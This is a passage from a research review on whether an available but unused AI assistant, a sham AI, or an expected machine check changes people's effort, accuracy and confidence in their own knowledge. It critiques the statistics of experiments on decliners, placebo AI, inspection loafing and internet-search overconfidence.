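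People who had earlier had access to the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They also skipped slightly more, 10% compared with 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues then divided the AI group by how people said they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
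| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant offered | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who had asked for direct answers did worst. The 37 who reported not using the assistant skipped as often as the control group and solved more. Chat records broadly support their reports, since 31 of the 37 sent no messages.

The decliners outperformed the control group by 12 percentage points on this measure, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 21, which excludes zero. This is weak evidence that an unused assistant makes people better at fractions, because the decliners were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Liu and colleagues warn that differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. The groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly, but so few easy problems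 are a poor test of the ability to solve hard ones.

The instructions encouraged people in the AI group to use the assistant, but the 37 decliners did the work themselves for no extra pay. Such people may be the least likely to slacken when help is available. The control group also had different instructions, which encouraged people to use pen and paper and take their time.

The timing of the test limits what we can learn from it about availability. Nobody had the assistant for the last three problems, and it was removed without warning. The results therefore suggest that declining help did no lasting damage over a session of about 15 minutes, but they don't show how hard the decliners worked while the assistant was still there.

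### Writing without sending a query

In the third experiment, reported in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could create things just by thinking. ChatGPT was available to 212 of them throughout the task. Online raters who didn't know which writers had access to it scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

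People who used ChatGPT scored 0.41 points higher than people without access. The published rates of use imply that 49 people had access but sent no queries. They scored 0.08 points lower than people without access, not a significant difference. Atzori and colleagues conclude that the benefit of AI came entirely from active use.

This is a reasonable conclusion about the benefit, but it doesn't establish that the offer had no effect on decliners. The 0.08-point difference has a standard error of 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with decliners losing as much as users gained.

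Atzori and colleagues adjust for gender, a test of creative potential and text length, but don't otherwise correct for selection. If the offer of AI led decliners to make less effort and write shorter texts, and shorter texts scored lower, adjusting for length would hide that part of the loss. They also found that people with more books at home and less experience of AI were more likely to decline, but they didn't adjust for either when comparing scores. If people who own more books tend to write better, the decliners should have scored above average without AI, so their average scores could hide a loss.

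### What the comparisons can exclude

The table shows all three experiments. For the puzzles, it gives odds ratios converted to approximate percentage points, using the probe scores as a baseline.

| Task | Decliners minus comparison group | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, no time limit | +7 points | −5 to +17 |
| Puzzles solved, 30-second limit | −2 points | −10 to +8 |
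| Fractions solved after AI was removed | +12 points | +3 to +21 |
| Fractions skipped after AI was removed | 0 points | −8 to +8 |
| Creativity score, out of 10 | −0.08 | −0.53 to +0.37 |

These intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that people who declined help would have scored higher anyway. Such a head start would hide a loss, so the experiments are better at ruling out a large benefit than a moderate loss. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have raised scores on the timed puzzles by more than about 8 points. But it could have lowered them by 10 points even if the decliners had no head start, and by 15 if they had a head start of 5 points.

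People who declined the AI's help probably still put some effort into the puzzles, because accuracy on them depends heavily on effort. On the probe, the 30-second limit lowered accuracy by 14 points, while money and feedback raised it by 22. If they had mostly stopped thinking after declining help, their scores should have fallen noticeably.

A smaller reduction in effort could easily go unnoticed. If the offer reduced people's thinking by a fifth as much as the time limit did, and accuracy fell in proportion, the loss would be about 3 points, well inside both intervals for the puzzles. Effort can also fall without any change in accuracy, for example if Ana has the right answer and doesn't bother to check it. In a single session, skipping the check saves her time and does her no harm, but it would still be a change in how she thinks.

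### Time, effort ratings and brain activity

Yu and colleagues measured effort more directly, using a hidden timer and asking people to rate their mental effort. In their first study, 498 people could choose whether to use a chatbot on each of four tasks. When they chose to work without it, they rated their effort at an average of 1.99 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, people who had to work without a chatbot gave an average rating of 2.36. The difference could mean that people put in less effort when a chatbot is available, even if they don't use it, but the two ratings come from separate studies.

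Another possible explanation is that people who had a choice kept the tasks they found easy and gave the chatbot the ones they found hard. That would make working alone seem easier and working with the chatbot seem harder, and the ratings show both differences. For tasks done with the chatbot, people who chose to use it rated their effort at 2.11, while people who had to use it rated theirs at 1.74. The average rating over all tasks was about 2.05 in both studies, which also fits this explanation. The studies had different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no good evidence that the chatbot's availability reduced effort.

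In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes also recorded how students spent their time. Students allowed to use AI took about as long on the task as those who weren't, but spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. About a third of the students with permission didn't use AI. The averages combine them with the students who did, so we can't tell whether the non-users' use of time changed.

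Studies of brain activity have mostly compared people who use AI with people who can't, or compared different ways of using it. These comparisons don't show what happens when someone has an AI assistant available but doesn't use it. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* describes an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, in which students' brains were less engaged when they wrote an essay with ChatGPT than when they had no online tools. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) uses brain activity, heart rate and other physical signals to compare programming with and without AI. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compares ways of using AI among high-school students and finds no significant differences in brain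 activity.

*The Vibe Paradox* (2026) also studied people using AI, but its method could help. The researchers divided recordings of programmers' brain activity into two-second windows and used screen recordings to match each window to what the programmer was doing, such as writing a prompt or reading code. Researchers could use the same method to isolate the time people spend thinking before they first consult an assistant, and compare it with the same stage of the task in people who have no assistant.

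### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to measure effort while people believe they can consult the assistant but before any of them has done so. Researchers could do this by delaying access. Participants would solve puzzles with a chat panel on the screen. On a random half of the puzzles, a message would truthfully say that the assistant will open after 60 seconds, and on the rest, that it will stay closed. After 60 seconds, everyone would enter their best answer so far, and only then would the assistant open on the puzzles where it was promised.

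Nobody could consult the assistant before giving this first answer, so selection wouldn't matter, and the researchers wouldn't have to break a promise. They could record accuracy, how long people work before typing anything, how much rough working they write down, and whether they look at the puzzle or the chat panel. Pay should depend only on the final answer, because paying for the first one would remove the main reason to hold back effort.

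A fall in effort during the delay could mean only that people were sensibly waiting for help. To find out whether an assistant also affects people who don't intend to use it, the researchers could randomly assign people to three groups: one with an assistant that costs almost as much as a right answer earns, one with a free assistant, and one with none. Hardly anyone would pay the high price, so nearly everyone in the first group would decline. The researchers could then compare that group's average with that of the group without an assistant, and selection would matter very little.

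Varying the assistant's price would also help to explain any effect. If people only weigh costs and benefits, an assistant that is too expensive to use should leave their effort unchanged, while a free one should reduce it. If effort also fell with the expensive assistant, the cause must be something other than having a cheaper alternative to working alone, such as distraction or a feeling that working alone is a waste of time.

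Researchers would also need to randomly vary participants' experience with the assistant. Dupre and Ball's students kept rehearsing until they had seen the reminders work, so an experiment with newcomers might miss the effect. But using an assistant also changes later choices. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. Researchers running the experiment could therefore give a random half of each group practice with the assistant on unrelated problems. They could also analyze the first puzzle of the main task separately, since nobody would have used the assistant in that task before then.

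The group without an assistant must have no access to AI, which is hard to ensure online. Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment in computer labs, where students put away their phones and supervisors watched for unauthorised use of AI. The same precautions would work here, but they would make it expensive to test enough people. If people without an assistant solve 46% of the puzzles, an experiment would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point fall, assuming one answer from each person. Giving each person several puzzles would reduce that number.

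## Believing that a machine is helping or checking

A sham assistant that does nothing lets researchers measure the effect of believing that a machine is helping, without having to account for who chose to use it. People may also behave differently if they believe they share the work with a machine that checks it before or after they do. Experiments on shared work are harder to interpret because people can often see what the machine has found.

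### An AI that did nothing

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was adapting the difficulty of word puzzles to them. Participants had 45 seconds to rearrange each set of scrambled letters into a word. There was no AI, and within each experiment everyone's puzzles came from the same pool.

The first experiment compared three groups, with 255 people in the analysis. The experimenters told one group that the AI was reading their heart rate and emotions through the webcam, another that it was responding to their errors, and the third that nothing would adjust the puzzles. People in the error group expected to do better than people with no AI, and afterwards they thought they had. The webcam story had no detectable effect on either rating, and neither story had a detectable effect on accuracy.

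In the second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it. This time the story raised expectations, perhaps because each person could compare the two conditions. People expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 in each condition, so their forecasts happened to be more accurate with the sham AI. After finishing, they still rated their performance higher with the AI.

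The data from the second experiment were 7.7 times as likely if the AI story had no effect on accuracy as if it had one. They are still compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a bigger advantage from the AI tended to have one (a correlation of 0.28), and they suggest that the belief itself helps. But the average effect was close to zero, so if people who expected a lot gained, people who expected little must have done worse with the AI than without it. Fatigue could also explain the correlation. Someone who was tired by the second set of puzzles might have forecast a lower score for that set and then got one, whatever they had been told about the AI.

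### Faster responses in a letter task

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did report an effect on performance. In the task, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and people pressed a key to show which of two similar letters, such as E or F, they had seen. Each person did 200 trials with a sham AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive". Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI adapt the pace of the task to their stress. The experimenters told about half the participants that the AI had improved people's performance in the past, and the others that it had worsened performance and was unreliable.

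With the AI "active", the 58 people in the performance analysis responded in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.1% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it "inactive". The negative description made no detectable difference to either result. People given that description still tended to expect the AI to help.

Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence about each letter until they have enough to decide. On this analysis, when people thought the AI was on, they gathered evidence faster and waited for slightly more of it before responding. That would explain how they could be both faster and more accurate.

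These differences are very small. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session, about three times the AI's apparent effect of 7 milliseconds. That effect is only 0.12 standard deviations of the differences within people. A simple test on each person's two averages would give a p-value of about 0.36, which is far from significant. Kloft and colleagues got much stronger evidence by analysing about 22,500 separate responses with a model that let people differ in overall speed but not in how much the AI affected them. Such a model can make an average effect look more certain than it is.

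When the experimenters revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. The apparent effect was no larger for believers than for sceptics, which is odd if belief caused it. However, people may have been reluctant to admit they had been fooled, so their answers are a poor guide to what they believed during the task.

Kloft and colleagues then ran an online study in which 90 people read the negative description. About half had to show they understood it before continuing. Even they expected to be somewhat faster and better with the AI, though they no longer expected to give more correct answers. This confirms that a discouraging description doesn't easily remove people's optimism about AI. But the participants never did the letter task, so the study couldn't test whether the effect on performance replicates.

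### A computer mouse with imaginary AI

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) also tested performance, but with a different task, in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. They asked 28 students to click on targets of various sizes and distances with an ordinary mouse. Each student did this with no AI, with AI that supposedly predicted and smoothed the cursor's movements, and with AI that supposedly read signals from a sensor on their free hand. The students rated their expected performance on a seven-point scale at 3.6 without AI and about 5.6 with either kind.

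Speed, accuracy and workload ratings hardly changed. In interviews, though, many students described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and a few thought it had made them overshoot. None suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked about it directly.

The table shows performance in all three sets of experiments. For the mouse, the measure combines speed and accuracy into bits of information per second.

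| Task and supposed AI | People | With sham AI | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles solved, AI responding to errors | 177 | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| Word puzzles solved, AI reading the webcam | 162 | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Word puzzles solved, same people in both conditions | 75 | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Letters identified | 58 | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Time to identify a letter | 58 | 604 ms | 611 ms |
| Mouse performance, predictive AI | 28 | 5.57 bits/s | 5.54 bits/s |
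| Mouse performance, sensor AI | 28 | 5.60 bits/s | 5.54 bits/s |

The letter and mouse studies reached opposite conclusions from similar numbers. People were about 1% faster at the letter task with the sham AI, and about 1% better with the sensor mouse. An effect this small might be real, but testing that would take far larger studies. Researchers would need about 550 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a within-person difference of 0.12 standard deviations.

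Aalto University's news release, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, is therefore too confident. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, also concludes in it that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. This is a reasonable worry about studies that ask people how well they did or whether they liked the system, because sham AI can raise such ratings. It is much less of a worry when a study measures performance and finds a large gain.

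### Taking more risks

Belief in an AI could also change people's choices without changing their ability. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, studied this with a card game. Players turn over cards one at a time to win points, but lose many points if they turn over one of the few loss cards. The more cards they turn over before stopping, the more risk they take.

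Villa and colleagues analysed data from 27 people playing a card game and report that they took more risks when told that an AI was helping them, depending on how much they expected it to help. The players saw the cards face up for a second before a computer shuffled them too quickly to follow. All of them wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. For half of the game, the experimenters told them that an AI was using these recordings to tune an inaudible sound that would help them track the cards, but they played no sound.

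Turning over more cards is sensible for someone who believes they know where the loss cards are, so the result doesn't show that the device made people more willing to gamble. They may have been willing to take only as much risk as before, but underestimated the risk they were taking. People who saw an AI's wrong answers about films made a similar mistake, answering more often because they were more confident. The experimenters also didn't control how much each person expected from the device, and people who expected a lot may differ from the rest in other ways.

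After the game, players were on average close to neutral about whether the device had improved their performance. Their average rating was 4.1 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where the midpoint is 4. Villa and colleagues report that players still believed in the device, but they tested the average against 3, which they treat as the undecided answer.

### Inspecting after a robot

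All these machines were supposed to improve the person's own performance, but a machine that shares the work gives people a reason to do less of it. Psychologists call this social loafing, working less hard in a group than alone. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Maximilien Ringelmann, who measured how hard men pulled on a rope. The larger the group, the further its pull fell short of the sum of its members' individual pulls. Poor coordination explains some of the shortfall, but later research found that people also try less hard.

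Researchers disagree about why people put in less effort when they work with others. People may feel less responsible, they may see that the job will get done without their full effort, or they may slow down to match colleagues who are slacking. The first two explanations could apply to working with a reliable machine, but the third probably couldn't.

Stieglitz and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 102 people judged car reviews with the help of a chatbot. They report signs of loafing, but participants were consulting the chatbot, and the study measured loafing by their agreement with questionnaire statements such as "the assistant made the task easier", which someone could agree with after working as hard as ever.

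In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and students moved a small square over them to bring each part into focus, so the researchers could record how much of each board students looked at and for how long. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. Both groups had watched the robot at work, so its presence in the room can't explain a difference between them.

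The researchers had scripted the robot's marks, which were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

The two groups put in about the same visible effort. Both uncovered around nine-tenths of each image, and their search times fell from about 19 seconds per image to 11. Both groups also reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

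This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the two groups were small and differed by one defect.

Other possible explanations don't involve trying less hard. Before the robot's first mistake, students in its group had gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects, while the others had been finding defects all along. People tend to miss things they rarely find, so the robot's group may have missed more because they had learned that unmarked defects were rare. They may also have noticed a faint scratch and decided it didn't count, because a reliable robot had left it unmarked.

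A student who sees a board without a mark learns that the robot found nothing. This is like the "1869" that appeared on Ana's screen before she had asked for anything. The experiment therefore measures how students respond to the robot's findings, combined with any effect of having a machine as a partner.

### Second inspectors who can't see the first result

Researchers can separate the two by telling people that they have a partner but hiding the partner's findings. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) did this in experiments on double inspection. The supposed partners were people, not machines, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in about a tenth of them. Some worked alone, some believed they were doing the first of two inspections,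 and some believed they were doing the second.

In the blinded experiment, none of the 60 participants saw a partner's marks. The three groups searched about the same area for about the same time. People working alone found an average of 3.6 of the nine targets in each block, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, but these differences were not significant. Knowing that someone else would do the same job, or had already done it, didn't noticeably reduce effort.

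In the nonblinded experiment (57 participants), second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by the first inspector. The marks were correct in the first three blocks and absent from the fourth.

| Nonblinded experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 7.6 s | 8.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
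| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found about as many unmarked targets as people working alone. The clearest difference was in false alarms, which were much rarer among second inspectors than in either other group. They seem to have become reluctant to mark anything their partner had left unmarked. If the students with the robot became reluctant in the same way, they could have marked fewer defects without searching any less attentively.

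The second inspectors in this experiment may have avoided the loss seen with the robot because their partner's failure was easier to notice. The robot missed five defects but kept marking others, whereas the human partner's marks stopped altogether. Cymek found that second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in the last block, while the other groups searched less.

Each group had only about 20 people, so neither experiment could rule out a moderate reduction in effort. Other studies that Cymek describes did find loafing. When people inspected chemicals while doing two other tasks, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone. In a document-checking study, second readers spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been less reliable.

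### Why help and checking can have opposite effects

Suppose Ana is inspecting circuit boards and wonders whether to look at one again. Another look has a chance *h* of finding a defect that she missed, and costs her *c* in time and effort. Someone or something will check the board after her, and would catch that defect with probability *r*. If catching a defect is worth one point, another look pays when

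$$h(1-r) > c$$

Suppose another look has a 10% chance of finding a defect and loses Ana 0.04 points. With no later check, she should look again. If she believes that an AI is sharpening her eyesight, she might raise *h* to 12%, which gives her slightly more reason to continue. If she believes that an AI will catch 95% of what she misses, another look is worth only 0.005 points, so she should stop. She should stop if she believes the AI will catch anything more than 60%.

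An earlier check works in a similar way. If a robot has already found 95% of the defects, few remain for Ana to find, so *h* is lower.

People who believe a machine is helping them can try harder because they expect more from each attempt. They can also become faster or bolder because they feel surer of what they have already done. If people believe a machine will reliably catch their mistakes, those mistakes matter less. The same product can encourage both beliefs. For example, a writing assistant might lead someone to attempt a harder sentence and then proofread it less carefully.

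The calculation leaves out what other people will think of Ana. Inspectors whose marks go to a colleague may want to look competent, and people are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who did what. In Cymek's nonblinded experiment, first inspectors spent about a second longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

People's own experience with a partner also matters. In one study that Cymek describes, the experimenters told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. This made no difference to how many flaws they found, probably because they could see that the partner had missed about a third of the flaws. Loafing should therefore be most likely when people have long watched the machine succeed, nobody evaluates their own contribution, and other work competes for their attention. Believing that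 a machine is helping is more likely to improve performance when no one will correct the person's mistakes and effort or confidence can affect the result. No one corrected mistakes in the sham-AI experiments, yet the improvement was tiny or absent.

### Knowing that an AI will check afterwards

People who work first and expect a later check are a purer test of availability than people who receive marked boards, because they have seen none of the checker's findings. Cymek's first inspectors worked this way in both experiments, and they did not loaf. In an earlier study Cymek describes, people who expected a second inspection of ultrasound images of metal parts found about as many flaws as people who didn't.

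The same may not be true of an AI checker. A radiologist who knows that an AI will read each mammogram afterwards may trust it to catch more than a colleague would, and so see less reason to read carefully. The radiologist may also care less about impressing an AI than a colleague. But an AI that checks every reading could give a hospital a detailed record of each radiologist's mistakes, which might make radiologists more careful than occasional checks by a colleague would.

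Researchers could test this by randomly telling radiologists, before each batch of images, whether an AI will check it, and then hiding the AI's findings until the radiologists have recorded their own. The trial would have to be large because only about three to five in every thousand women screened have cancer. If radiologists normally find 90% of cancers, the trial would need roughly 680 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. At four cancers per thousand, that means about 170,000 examinations per group. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of baggage, and a trial could add images with known cancers. But the radiologists would then find cancer more often than usual, which might itself keep them alert.

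Such a trial would have to count false alarms as well as missed cancers. If the AI can add suspicious cases but not remove any, radiologists may stop flagging doubtful ones, since the AI can still pick them up. If it can also remove cases, they may flag more, since a false alarm will do the patient less harm.

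## How access to knowledge changes people's estimate of their own

People who thought an AI was adapting word puzzles to them believed they had done better, although they solved no more puzzles. People may similarly overestimate their own knowledge when they can get the answers from other people or the internet. In the simplest test of this, people learn only that somebody else understands a subject.

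### Understanding that belongs to other people

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) gave participants short descriptions of invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. They told participants whether scientists understood each phenomenon, but not how it worked. Participants then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Since nobody had received an explanation, the ratings should have been equally low whether or not scientists understood the phenomenon.

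According to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), the 69 people in the first experiment gave low average ratings of their own understanding of a phenomenon, but the average was higher when scientists understood it (2.42) than when they didn't (1.79).

The second experiment, with 106 people, added phenomena that scientists understood but couldn't discuss because the explanation was a government secret. The average rating was 1.93 when the explanation was public, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when nobody had one. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect occurs only when people could in principle get the explanation. But the average for the secret phenomena is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so secrecy may have reduced the effect without removing it, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect half of a small effect.

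Two further experiments dealt with other explanations. People might claim to understand something because it is embarrassing not to when others do, or they might be rating how understandable the phenomenon is. In an experiment with 244 people, describing the phenomena as easy or hard to understand did not change the effect, as it should have if either explanation were right. Another 257 people read even shorter descriptions, with a reminder that describing something is not explaining it. They still rated their own understanding higher when scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10 on average) than when scientists didn't (1.90).

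Participants had no explanation to consult, so these results isolate the effect of availability unusually well. The effects are small, though. A difference of 0.2 points would result if one person in five moved up one step on the scale and everyone else stayed the same. The knowledge was also available only in the sense that it was public, which is quite different from having an assistant open on the screen.

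Other researchers have found the effect with different topics. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) reports five experiments with 1,767 people that found it for public policies. It appeared among both liberals and conservatives and persisted despite several attempts to eliminate it. A master's thesis by Ashley Jones (2018) on how jurors interpret a new scientific finding also found the effect. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical article on intellectual humility, cites a similar result by Zeveney and Marsh for psychiatric disorders.

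This leaves open whether other people's knowledge raises a person's estimate or other people's ignorance lowers it. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, tested this with Chinese students by adding descriptions that didn't mention whether experts understood the phenomenon. The students' average rating of their own understanding was 2.88 when experts understood it, 2.60 when they didn't and 2.78 when the description didn't say. Only the drop from 2.78 to 2.60 was statistically significant. So the main effect may be that people lower their estimate of their own understanding when they learn that experts don't understand the phenomenon.

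The data are somewhat messy. The analysis left out about a third of the 322 participants, and the rest answered faster than the researchers had hoped. Of the three phenomena borrowed from Sloman and Rabb, only the glowing rock had a clearly higher rating when scientists understood it, while helium rain had a lower average rating.

The direction matters for AI. If people normally assume that someone understands how things work, they already have whatever boost that assumption gives them. Ana may feel she has some idea why the Suez Canal needs no locks because she assumes engineers know. Opening an assistant doesn't change that assumption, so on this evidence it might add little to her confidence. But nobody has shown that the students' default rating works this way, and an answer she can get in ten seconds might feel more like her own than one in an engineering library.

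### Searching for one answer and feeling able to explain another

In Fisher, Goddu and Keil's 2015 paper, *Searching for Explanations*, some participants searched the internet for explanations of everyday matters, such as how a zipper works, while others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher calls this an illusion created by searching online.

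The result is an availability effect under a strict definition, because nobody had looked up the questions they were rating. But the searchers had looked up other questions online minutes earlier, and those searches could have raised their ratings even if having the internet at hand contributed nothing.

The researchers used nine experiments to narrow down the cause. To check whether searchers had just learned more, one version had the comparison group read the same explanations that the searchers found, but the difference remained. The difference disappeared when people reached the same page through a link instead of searching for it. People still rated themselves higher even after searches that the researchers had filtered to return nothing useful.

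The failed searches are the strongest evidence that people weren't just crediting themselves with information they had picked up. The link condition is the most informative about availability. People who clicked the link were using the internet, and a search engine was as available to them as to everyone else, but their ratings didn't rise, so something about searching was necessary.

In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the main result across four experiments. People who searched for explanations again rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Because both groups had the explanations, this too is evidence about searching rather than about having the internet.

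In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, having internet access without searching did not raise people's ratings of their unaided ability to answer factual questions. Summaries can easily lose this distinction between access and searching. *Too humble for words* cites a review as showing that people rate this ability higher when the internet is "accessible to them", which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

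### Predicting a score without the internet

Unlike a rating from 1 to 7, a predicted score can be checked against an actual score. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, asked people to answer ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then predict how many they would get right on a second quiz without outside help. Reynolds (2021), in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, reports that people who had used Google predicted higher scores. When Ward gave people the second quiz, those who had used Google did no better than the others.

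People who had used Google also scored higher on a questionnaire about "cognitive self-esteem", in which they rated how well they think, how well they remember and how good they are at finding information elsewhere. It is reasonable for people to feel better at finding information after finding some. The higher ratings for memory are harder to justify, since looking things up doesn't test memory.

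One experiment in an earlier version of the work, Ward's (2013) dissertation *One with the Cloud*, comes closer to isolating the effect of availability. Ward told some people to check their quiz answers with Google, forbade others to use it, and gave a third group no instructions about it. The 511 people in the analysis took part online, so the third group could have searched if they liked. Only those told to use Google rated their abilities higher. Those who were free to search did not differ significantly from those who were forbidden to and, if anything, seem to have rated themselves slightly lower.

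So being free to search had no detectable effect on people's opinion of themselves, though with roughly 170 people per group, Ward would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. Some people in the uninstructed group may also have searched, but that should have raised their ratings, which makes the lack of a difference more convincing. People who were banned from searching still had the internet on the same computer, so the experiment varied permission more than access.

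Ward also found that the effect depends on how hard the questions are. Ward's dissertation reports an experiment with 359 people who answered easy, moderate or hard questions. These are their average ratings of their own memory, where higher numbers mean more confidence:

| Questions | Without Google | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.31 | 5.43 |
| Moderate | 4.26 | 4.92 |
| Hard | 4.67 | 4.80 |

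Across the whole questionnaire, Google made a significant difference only for the moderate questions. Ward's explanation is that people know at once whether they can answer an easy question, and know that they could never have answered a hard one. With a moderate question, the answer seems to be somewhere in their memory, so when Google supplies it, they think they knew it all along.

The gap may also come partly from a loss of confidence among people without Google, and not only from a gain among those who had it. In the table, the ratings of people with Google fall steadily as the questions get harder. Without Google, people who had faced moderate questions rated their memory lower than people who had faced hard ones, perhaps because failing at a question you feel you ought to know is more discouraging than failing at an impossible one. The uninstructed group in the other experiment doesn't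 settle this, because most of them had presumably struggled with the quiz too.

### Why searching might raise the estimate

Ward's preferred explanation is that people mistake what they found online for what they remembered. To test this directly, his last experiment had people answer 50 questions with Google or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page, then judge where each answer had come from when they saw those questions again mixed with 20 new ones. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* reports that people who had used Google were far less accurate, and more likely to claim online answers as their own. That is good evidence that the confusion happens, but it doesn't show that the confusion causes the higher predictions. The two groups also differed in more than one way, since the Wikipedia group read longer pages and didn't have to search.

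Another possible explanation is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. If answers come quickly, people may take the ease as a sign of their own ability. Ward made Google take 25 seconds to show results, and people who used this slow version were no more confident than people with no Google at all. The slow version gave the same answers as normal Google, so the extra confidence people had with normal Google must depend on how the search felt or what people did while they waited.

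Fluency can raise confidence without any tool. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves, even though the video taught them almost nothing about how to do it.

But the slow searches also gave people 25 seconds to notice that they didn't know the answer. This suggests a simpler explanation, that people who search immediately never find out what they know. If Ana looks up ten answers in a row, she doesn't learn how many she would have got right on her own. When she is asked to predict her score on a similar quiz, she has little to go on except those ten right answers. She may lower that number to allow for not having Google, but by too little.

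In *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, Flanagin and Lew (2022) ran an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. They had 178 people answer 15 trivia questions. One group searched for each answer as fast as possible. A second group thought about each question for at least six seconds before searching. A third wrote down their own answers to the whole quiz before searching. The first two groups each predicted, on average, that they would get 73% on a similar quiz without a search engine, while the third group predicted 62%.

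Committing to an answer lowered the predictions by 11 points, while the six-second wait did not lower them, which suggests that speed was not what mattered. A person who thinks only vaguely about a question can believe they more or less knew the answer, but that is hard to believe after typing "I really don't know". Ward found the same thing when he made people write down their answers before using Google. According to Flanagin and Lew, Pieschl (2021) also linked searching before answering to overestimation, and found that having to answer questions reduces it.

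Success alone might also raise people's confidence in their memory. Ward told some people who had answered without Google that they had got eight out of ten right, whatever their real score. Sanchez (2022), in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, reports that those who believed this were as confident in their memory as people who had used Google, while those who didn't were as confident as people who had neither Google nor feedback. This suggests that Google users feel the way anyone does after a good result. However, as with the decliners, people sorted themselves into the groups being compared, and someone who readily believes they got eight out of ten probably thought well of their memory beforehand.

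In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, people rated their own knowledge more highly even after failed searches, which the pleasure of finding a good result can't explain. Source confusion doesn't explain it either, because these people had found nothing to confuse with their own knowledge. It seems that the effect has more than one cause and that the questionnaires and ratings in these studies don't all measure the same thing.

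### What people are rating

Someone rating their own knowledge may be judging what they know unaided, what they could work out with the tool, or how clever they are in general. Most of the disagreements above look different once these three judgments are separated.

Suppose Ana would get a share *u* of the answers right by herself and a share *t* with an assistant. If she lets the assistant creep into her estimate with a weight *w*, her estimate is

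$$r = (1-w)\,u + w\,t$$

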